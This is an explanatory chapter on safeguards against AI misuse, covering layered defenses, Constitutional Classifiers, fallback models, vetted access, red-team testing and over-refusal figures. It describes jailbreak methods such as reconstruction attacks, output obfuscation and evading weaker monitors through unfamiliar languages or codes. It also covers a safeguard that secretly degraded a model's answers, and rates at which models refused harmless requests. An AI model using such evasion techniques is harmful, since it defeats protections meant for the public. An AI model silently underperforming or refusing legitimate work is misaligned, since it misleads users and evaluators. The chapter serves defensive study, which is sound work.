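OpenAI's rule called for a referral when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said the activity it saw in June didn't meet this threshold. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, an American law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police but the company's leaders decided not to.

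OpenAI argued that too many referrals to the police could do harm, for example by distressing a young person when officers arrive unannounced. Attacks are so rare that most referrals, like most flags in the earlier scam example, would probably be false alarms. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expected officers to visit.

Companies have good reasons to report credible, serious threats to police even when the danger is not imminent, although police would then receive more false alarms. A company sees only the conversation, while police may know about earlier incidents or whether the person has access to weapons. Requiring imminence also rules out a warning about someone who is still months from acting, when there is most time to intervene. Once a company has banned the account, it may learn nothing more about the person.

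According to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI's vice-president Ann O'Leary said that the company would refer the same account to police if it discovered it today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Eby blamed the company for walking away from mediation. British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

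The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without those conversations, the public can't judge whether OpenAI misapplied its threshold or set it too high. Even with them, it may be impossible to tell whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

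## Mitigations in the model, the product and the account

Suppose an investigator at the invented chat service discovers that a scammer has obtained 40 love letters from the model. The model wrote them, no filter stopped them, and for a month nobody noticed how the account was behaving. The company could correct any of these failures, but retraining the model changes the answers that everyone gets, while closing the account affects one user.

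Microsoft sorts safeguards into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and "positioning", meaning what people learn about the product. It treats blocking users as part of running a service. Account measures are worth counting as a fifth layer because they control a person's access over time and don't depend on any single answer from the model.

| Layer | What it acts on | Example at the chat service | Misuse it can't stop |
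|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The answers the model tends to give | Training to refuse requests for scam scripts | Requests that look innocent |
| Safety system | Each request and answer | A classifier that blocks scam messages | Harm spread over many harmless-looking conversations |
| Application | What users can do in one product | A tool that writes only short dating profiles | Use of the same model through another product |
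| Positioning | What people know about the product | Published rules and advice | Anyone who ignores the rules |
| Account | One person's access | An hourly limit, or a ban | People who return under a new identity |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "defense in depth" for combining imperfect safeguards. If the model refuses 90% of scam requests and a classifier, on its own, blocks 90% of scam answers, only 1% of requests succeed, assuming the two fail independently. If the wordings that get past the model also get past the classifier, up to 10% could succeed.

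### Refusals and safe partial answers

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable responses, or by rewarding it when it refuses. The refusals work in every application that uses the model, and they add almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer.

OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models don't always handle harmful requests better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models.

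A refusal is also a crude response when the user's purpose is unclear. Suppose someone asks how romance scammers win people's trust and asks to see the messages they send. The user could be a bank employee or a beginner scammer. The model can give a safe partial answer, which helps with the legitimate purpose but leaves out what a criminal would need most. It could explain the warning signs, such as excuses for never meeting, without writing messages that a scammer could send.

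A developer can train a model to give safe, useful answers by scoring each answer on both qualities. An answer that breaks the safety rules scores zero, however useful it is. Safe answers score higher the more useful they are, so a flat refusal scores lower than a good explanation of warning signs. The method is attractive for dual-use subjects because the model doesn't have to guess who is asking.

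Partial answers can still reveal too much, as some of Claude Opus 5's did in Anthropic's tests. A patient user can also combine several of them. On some subjects, such as nerve agents, even an outline might help an attacker, so the rules have to specify where the model should stop helping.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier outside the model adds a second check, and the company can update it without retraining the model. Microsoft's *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI*, an older guide, describes a filter that checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter rates each on a scale from safe to high and by default blocks anything rated medium or above. A polite request for money fits none of these categories, so a company worried about romance scams would need another classifier.

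Anthropic builds some of its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that includes nerve agents. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. When the rules change, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

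Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation of these classifiers. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming but refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic developed a less restrictive version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, although bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak.

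Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that still worked. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". Some of these tricks made the model much less capable, lowering its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Others reduced its ability less, so attackers might find a disguise that preserves most of it.

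The first generation of classifiers was vulnerable partly because it checked questions and answers separately. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless the classifier also has the question that set them up as code words. Anthropic built an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human red teaming, but used 50% more compute.

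To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper check in front. While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

score = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

A probe uses the model's activations to score an exchange, and training sets the probe's weights so that harmful exchanges usually get high scores. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's answer much more easily than its activations.

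The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary published by the United Nations University, reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The final decision gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.

Suppose the probe and classifier scores both run from 0 to 1, and the system blocks an exchange when the weighted score reaches 0.6. A disguised recipe might score 0.9 on the probe but only 0.4 on the classifier. Its weighted score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.675, so the system blocks it. A chemistry student's question might score 0.7 on the probe and 0.1 on the classifier, for a weighted score of 0.43, so the system answers it.

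The next generation was cheaper and made fewer mistakes:

| | First generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Additional computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks that testers found | One | None |

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the newer system, reports that the system uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts.

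At 10 million conversations a day, each counted as one exchange, the chat service's probe would flag about 550,000 a day. Refusing all of them would make the product unbearable. With the second stage, the system would wrongly refuse about 5,000 a day, compared with 38,000 for the first-generation system.

However, the service shouldn't expect such a low error rate from a classifier for romance scams. Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, where the subject itself, unlike love, is often a warning sign. A firm that rents another company's model also normally can't read the activations, so it can't build its own probe.

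### Safeguards in the product

A firm that builds an application can add system instructions, which the model receives before the user's messages. Microsoft's sample instructions forbid the model to produce hateful or violent content, or to change or reveal the instructions.

Providers can change such instructions quickly. Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the instructions on its website, claude.ai, while it worked on better training for later models. Safety instructions on claude.ai also improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in both single questions and longer conversations. But firms that use the API write their own instructions and don't automatically get these improvements. A jailbreak may also override an instruction, since it is only text in the model's input.

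Limits built into the product are harder to bypass with a prompt. Suppose a dating site offers a profile writer in which users choose their hobbies and a tone from menus and receive two sentences. A scammer can get a profile from it but can't ask for a story about a hospital emergency. Microsoft also suggests preventing automatic posting to social media and stopping users from building their own API on top of a product. Both measures would make the tool less useful for running hundreds of fake profiles.

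An application can also show a prepared answer when it detects a particular kind of request. The chat service could respond to an obvious scam request with a fixed warning and the number of a fraud helpline. Rewording the request cannot make the fixed text more harmful, although the user may still evade the detector.

A narrow product can even let a developer offer a dangerous ability to more people. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, but all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which is powered by the model. Claude Security scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives customers much of the defensive benefit without an open text box where they could request an attack.

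General chat products can't restrict their users this tightly, because people value them for answering almost anything.

The positioning layer consists of documentation, usage guidelines and reminders that users are responsible for what they do with an answer. These mainly prevent mistakes by honest people. A notice that AI wrote a message could warn a scammer's victim, but the scammer can delete it. Clear rules also make it easier to justify a ban and judge an appeal.

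### Limits on the account

A rate limit caps how much one account can do in a given time. On a chat service, a cap of 100 messages an hour wouldn't slow a scammer with ten victims, but it would seriously hinder one who runs thousands of fake profiles.

Account limits also make jailbreaking harder. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the service suspends an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker then has only a 9.6% chance of succeeding with one account, and needs ten accounts to make the 100 attempts that would raise the chance to 63%. Identity checks help by making each new account harder to get.

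Most providers know too little about their users to enforce a rule that depends on who those users are. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

The provider also needs records to recognise misuse that develops over many requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, including when they reach the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Customers evidently disliked the rule, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the complaints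 the company had begun to address.

Appeals against bans protect innocent users and give staff examples of the filters' mistakes. Instead of banning a user, a provider can keep the account open but give the user less help with risky subjects, as OpenAI does with Astra.

### How Claude Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went first to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

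Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch, the system sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Another classifier does the same for work on building the most advanced language models.

In Fable 5.1, a later version, a request about cybersecurity goes through these steps:

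1. A probe checks the model's activations and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversation.
3. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation.
4. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers in place of Fable.

Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges, some altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks by automated red teamers. The company put extra weight on long tasks for agents, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

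Unlike the apps, the API blocks a flagged request by default and returns the reason. The developer of the application then decides whether to send the request to another model. Developers can also set Anthropic's system to do this automatically.

The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because an innocent user still gets an answer from a capable model. An attacker gets only the help Opus 4.8 already offers. In Anthropic's tests of cyber capabilities, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than the older model.

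A weaker model used as a fallback also needs good safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier rates danger from 0 to 100, and all harmful requests score at least 70. If it blocks requests that score 70 or more, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 25 points will let through requests that originally scored as high as 94. If it blocks requests that score 40 or more, the same jailbreak will let through only requests that originally scored below 65, none of which are harmful. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

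Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers, since it counts whole sessions and includes requests that the classifiers correctly flagged. The rate also varies widely between uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Some programmers could encounter fallbacks all the time, even though someone who uses Fable to edit letters may never see one.

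### What has changed since Fable 5's launch

One of Fable 5's original safeguards secretly made the model less effective when users asked for help building frontier language models, for example by altering their prompts. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this misleading and argued that it protected Anthropic's competitive position more than anyone's safety.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the secret measure with a visible fallback. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's apology. Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and will cause more false alarms. That is a real advantage of secrecy, but the disadvantage is greater, because people who don't know a safeguard has affected them can't report its mistakes.

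Anthropic has since adjusted the classifiers several times. In July 2026, it added one against a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported, but this caused more false alarms in routine programming. In August, it eased the biology safeguards, which had blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing.

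Everyday health questions now mostly go to Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, currently Opus 5. Classifiers have trouble telling beneficial uses of these subjects from harmful ones. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, because people who have the source code are more often defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches users and attackers. Anthropic expected far fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but still more than with Opus 5.

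Cybersecurity requests continued to go to Opus 4.8 instead of the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 itself redirects flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which may explain the choice.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names still refer to one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes the safeguards as the only difference between them. The basic design has therefore stayed the same through both updates, although which requests are blocked has changed.

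### How OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for a model that had crossed its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model refuses forbidden requests, classifiers check what gets past it, and offline detection later searches the records for misuse so that staff can disrupt it. Some of the classifiers use the model's activations, a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's refusals and into connecting evidence from different conversations.

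Mapping a company's network, exploiting a flaw in its mail server and deleting the server's logs could each be part of an authorised security test, but together they could also be steps in an attack. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI uses monitoring that takes the user's history of requests into account, and the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

This approach depends on the account's history. An attacker can open a new account, or steal one whose owner has used it legitimately for years. The refusals and classifiers therefore have to be strong enough to stop an unknown user's first attempt at misuse.

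A separate monitor addresses misalignment by watching for unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it can also interrupt innocent users. In ChatGPT or Codex, users may have to review an action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also slow or stop work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

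OpenAI's launch plan also restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get the same underlying model with more of its cybersecurity help blocked, much as Fable's users do. When Fable blocks a request, another model usually answers instead, whereas Astra refuses or interrupts the work.

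### Choosing the layer that fits the finding

When a tester finds one bad answer, staff should first try other wordings of the request. If only one wording produces the bad answer, a small fix may be enough. If many do, the model or the classifier has a more general weakness, and banning the person who found it would not stop other users from exploiting it.

The layers also take different amounts of time to change. A company can block a known prompt or edit a system instruction almost at once. In June 2026, Anthropic trained its classifier against the Amazon jailbreak in less than three weeks. The later rewrite of its biology rules took several weeks. Improvements to the model's behaviour often have to wait for the next release, as with Fable 5's answers about self-harm. Companies may therefore use a quick fix while they work on a better one.

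Some misuse is visible only across conversations, because each answer is acceptable on its own. If an account at the chat service asks for love letters to 40 people and gives the sender a different name and life story in each, no single letter reveals the fraud. Training the model to refuse love letters would also block thousands of sincere users. The service instead needs to link the account's conversations when monitoring for misuse, then apply a stricter setting or have a person review the account.

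When an organised group misuses a model, the company should act against all the group's accounts at once, because closing one warns the others. The fake dating agency in Cambodia used ChatGPT partly to translate between supervisors and workers, and it would make no sense to train a model to refuse translation in general. Identity checks and blocks on new registrations can slow a group's return. If investigators also find that the group relied on a particular jailbreak, the company should fix the weakness it exploits, because other groups may be using it too.

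### Vetted access and who gets it

Some people have good reasons to want the help that these safeguards block. Anthropic lets organisations apply for less restricted models through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI created Daybreak Blue for a similar purpose.

Vetting helps because it uses information that the request doesn't contain, such as the applicant's employer and previous work. In the earlier example, 1,000 people a day ask for code that could be used in an attack, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. If vetting admits 600 of the defenders and one of the attackers, the company stops nine attackers and obstructs 390 defenders. Refusing everyone would stop one more attacker but obstruct 600 more defenders.

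The objection concerns the 390 left out. They are likely to include small firms, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, because large companies can more easily prove their identity and have staff to handle the application. Attackers will use the strongest tools they can get against them, while the best defensive tools go to organisations that were already better protected.

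The early history of Mythos 5 gives this objection some support. Anthropic started with its existing partners and planned to expand access in consultation with the US government. After the suspension in June, access returned first to a set of US organisations. The biology programme was to begin with a few researchers. Interconnects makes the broader complaint that Anthropic's restrictions may entrench its lead, and concludes that open models are safer. Open models would remove the developer's control over access, but also most of the safeguards described here.

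Companies can narrow the gap without giving everyone full access. Fable 5.1 lets volunteers look for flaws in their own source code without having to apply, and Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes by November. Claude Security does less to narrow the gap because it requires an Enterprise plan.

Vetting also does not prevent all misuse. Thieves already steal API keys from ordinary customers, and a key that unlocks a less restricted model would be worth more to them. Developers therefore still need to monitor vetted accounts, and small organisations may find it harder to keep their keys safe.

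For abilities that could help someone attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon, vetting users is better than giving access to everyone or to no one. Whether vetting is fair depends largely on the entry requirements. A volunteer whose code runs on millions of computers may need access as much as a bank does. Anthropic and OpenAI could let outsiders judge fairness by publishing their criteria, how long applicants wait, and how often small organisations are approved compared with large ones.

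## Testing a mitigation and correcting it after release

After the invented chat service adds a classifier for scam messages, its staff test whether the classifier helps. They rerun the measurement set they used before the change, with the same judge and settings, and compare the success rates. They also attack the whole product with new methods. To check that it still answers legitimate requests, they send it sincere love letters, scenes from novels and questions from bank employees.

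### Comparing the old model with the new one

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals, 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is harder to say how much safer Astra is, because OpenAI's attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models. An attack that defeats Sol will often fail against a model with different weaknesses, even if that model is no safer overall.

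OpenAI's biology tests suggest how misleading such prompts can be about an older model. Sol refused only 10.3% of the jailbreaks in the most severe category. On a separate set of severe biology requests, drawn from synthetic data, red teaming and real use, it responded safely 94.3% of the time. Astra scored 98.2% on the jailbreaks and 99.8% on the other set. The jailbreaks test Sol against a skilled attacker who already knows its weaknesses. The other set is probably closer to what most people with bad intentions would try.

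A fairer comparison would give one attacker the same number of attempts against each model and have it develop its attacks from scratch each time. Suppose the chat service's old model refuses 60% of the attacks developed against it. The new model refuses 90% of those attacks, but only 75% of the attacks developed against it. Staff should then report an improvement from 60% to 75%. OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns are closer to this design, and Astra did better than its predecessors in them too. The improvement is therefore real, although the rise from 59% to 91.5% probably exaggerates it.

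### When two safeguards fail on the same attacks

These figures describe the model alone, but an attacker also has to get past the classifiers around it. Suppose a model lets through 8.5% of attacks, as Astra did in the cybersecurity test, and a hypothetical classifier misses 5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 85 would get past the model. If the two fail independently, the classifier would miss about four of those 85, so about 0.4% of all attacks would succeed.

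But all 50 of the classifier's misses could be among those 85 attacks. Then 5% of attacks succeed, about twelve times as many:

| Overlap between the failures | Attacks among the 85 that the classifier misses | Share of all attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| As much as chance would produce | About 4 | 0.4% |
| Partial | 20 | 2% |
| Complete | 50 | 5% |

The model and the classifier each have the same score in every row, so staff can't work out the overlap from those scores. They have to run the 85 successful attacks through the classifier and count how many it misses, or test the complete system from the start.

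It is optimistic to assume that safeguards fail independently, because attackers keep changing a request until it gets past all of them. OpenAI tries to reduce shared failures by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and from the systems that search records afterwards. This should prevent some of these failures, but it can't help much with a request that would look innocent to any reader.

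Even a 0.4% success rate gives an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts about a 35% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. OpenAI worries less about a single answer in biology, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. At a 0.4% success rate, someone who needed ten harmful answers would have to make about 2,350 attempts on average, which would give the provider many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because an attacker who finds one can use it at every step.

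### How long experts need to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems, partly by posing as an attacker. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading model in ten minutes. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

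The ratio compares only two attacks. The first used a weakness that was already public and the second required a new method, so the result depends partly on which methods were public at the time. Once found, the jailbreaks worked 98% of the time on the older model and 89% on the newer one. The newer safeguards made the first jailbreak take much longer to find but did little to limit what an attacker could get afterwards. The seven hours also reflect a specialist's skill, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

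By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The systems were usually much better protected against biological misuse than against misuse in other subjects. More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better, and an attacker can exploit a model's abilities by talking to it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The institute concluded that how well safeguards work depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

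Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's most recent safeguard study, from October 2026, found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that further training could undo the protection.

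The institute also broke the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so the public has no independent evidence that the repair worked. Developers could avoid this by leaving enough time before a launch for the same testers to attack the exact version that customers will get.

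OpenAI gave outside testers more help with Astra by letting the four private companies that tried to jailbreak it see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request. Ordinary users can't see this. To rate a jailbreak, OpenAI first checked whether it produced help that OpenAI's policies forbid, then how much it reduced the model's abilities. The second check matters because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working attack software.

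### What stricter safeguards cost

A developer can almost always stop more attacks by refusing more requests. Over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests, is the price. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, but in biology it became slightly more likely to do so. SecureBio, a non-profit group that studies biological risks, found a larger change in the same direction:

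| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unsafe responses to severe requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: unsafe responses to dual-use requests | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio: answers to requests that called for refusal | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and used different questions.

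Small increases in over-refusal affect many people because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose users ask 1,000 harmless biology questions for every severe request, and both kinds resemble those in OpenAI's test. For every 18,000 harmless questions and 18 severe requests, Astra would give about one fewer unsafe answer than Sol and wrongly refuse about 200 more questions. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe answer could help someone spread a disease, but it would not be worthwhile to prevent one scam letter.

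Adding safeguards blocks more legitimate requests, because each one makes its own mistakes. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and a classifier wrongly blocks 2%, up to 4% of legitimate requests fail. Two safeguards stop more attacks when their errors are independent, but they also block more innocent users.

A high refusal score can also hide over-refusal. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

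Some legitimate users lose help because of a deliberate rule. With ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a program proving that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. Defenders without vetted access lose nearly all of this help, and a company that counted only accidental refusals would miss that loss.

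Anthropic similarly distinguishes mistaken blocks from deliberate ones for Fable 5. The model's cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block debugging or the repair of known flaws, so Anthropic counts those blocks as mistakes. As a safety margin, it also chooses to block many low-risk requests, such as some searches for flaws that other models can already find. Two companies with equally frustrated users could therefore report very different false-positive rates, depending on which blocks they count as mistakes.

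Outside evaluators encountered both kinds of block when they tested Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the system switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

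Vals AI also gave Fable a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus answering whatever Fable refused, the score was 93%. When the evaluators counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions. A researcher using the API without the fallback would have received no answer to those questions. Most users would have met far fewer blocks, because these tests contain so much science. Anthropic has since relaxed its biology rules.

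Anthropic's rule of keeping users' requests for 30 days also reduced independent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have required giving Anthropic its private questions.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 drew the most anger for a safeguard that secretly weakened its help with building frontier language models. Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

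*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the objections to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

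Anthropic's reason for keeping a safeguard secret is that a visible one is easier to probe and so has to block more harmless requests. Mowshowitz accepts this but considers secrecy worse. In his example, openly downgrading 0.3% of queries does less harm than leaving people worried about sabotage on 3% of them, even if the secret safeguard rarely triggers.

Mowshowitz's argument is convincing. Secrecy also interferes with testing, because evaluators who receive a deliberately weakened answer will record it as the model's best effort. Some users insisted that the safeguard affected far more than 0.03% of traffic, and only Anthropic could check.

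A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that Anthropic had "made the wrong tradeoff". Making the safeguard visible addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still decides who may use its strongest model for frontier research.

### Launching in stages

Developers can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by first releasing a model to a few vetted organisations. OpenAI did this with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic did it with Mythos 5. Such a launch is safer because these organisations are unlikely to attack the system, but this also means developers learn little about how well the safeguards will work against people who want to.

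The chat service could instead try its new scam classifier on a random 1% of accounts, which have about 100,000 conversations a day. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of these conversations, staff will have about 500 mistakes to examine after one day. But if one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, the sample will contain only about ten scams a day. A classifier that misses one scam in ten will let through about one a day, and staff may never find it.

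A staged launch therefore reveals over-refusal much sooner than missed misuse. Staff will hear from frustrated customers within hours and may feel pressure to relax the classifier before they have evidence of how many scams it stops. They can partly correct this imbalance by having red-teamers attack the trial version while it runs.

Choosing accounts at random also lets the company compare similar groups with and without the classifier. If it introduced the classifier for everyone and romance scams fell in March, the drop might have happened anyway because fraudsters are busiest around Valentine's Day. If scams fell only among accounts with the classifier, staff could be much more confident that it was responsible. Some scammers might move to accounts without it, though, so the drop could be smaller once every account has it.

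### Responding to a reported jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend it. Officials had learned that Amazon's researchers could get around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models to see whether the reported answers gave attackers anything new. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. These results are a good reason to think that the reported answers added little danger, but they are weaker evidence about what else other people might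 have obtained with the technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in getting its model back on sale.

The company trained a classifier anyway, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't predict how well Fable will resist new techniques. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both versions extremely strong, but gives no figures.

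Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
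- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

A jailbreak that helps attackers no more than existing tools do gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score 0 because every security scanner detects it. By the same rule, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score 0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right.

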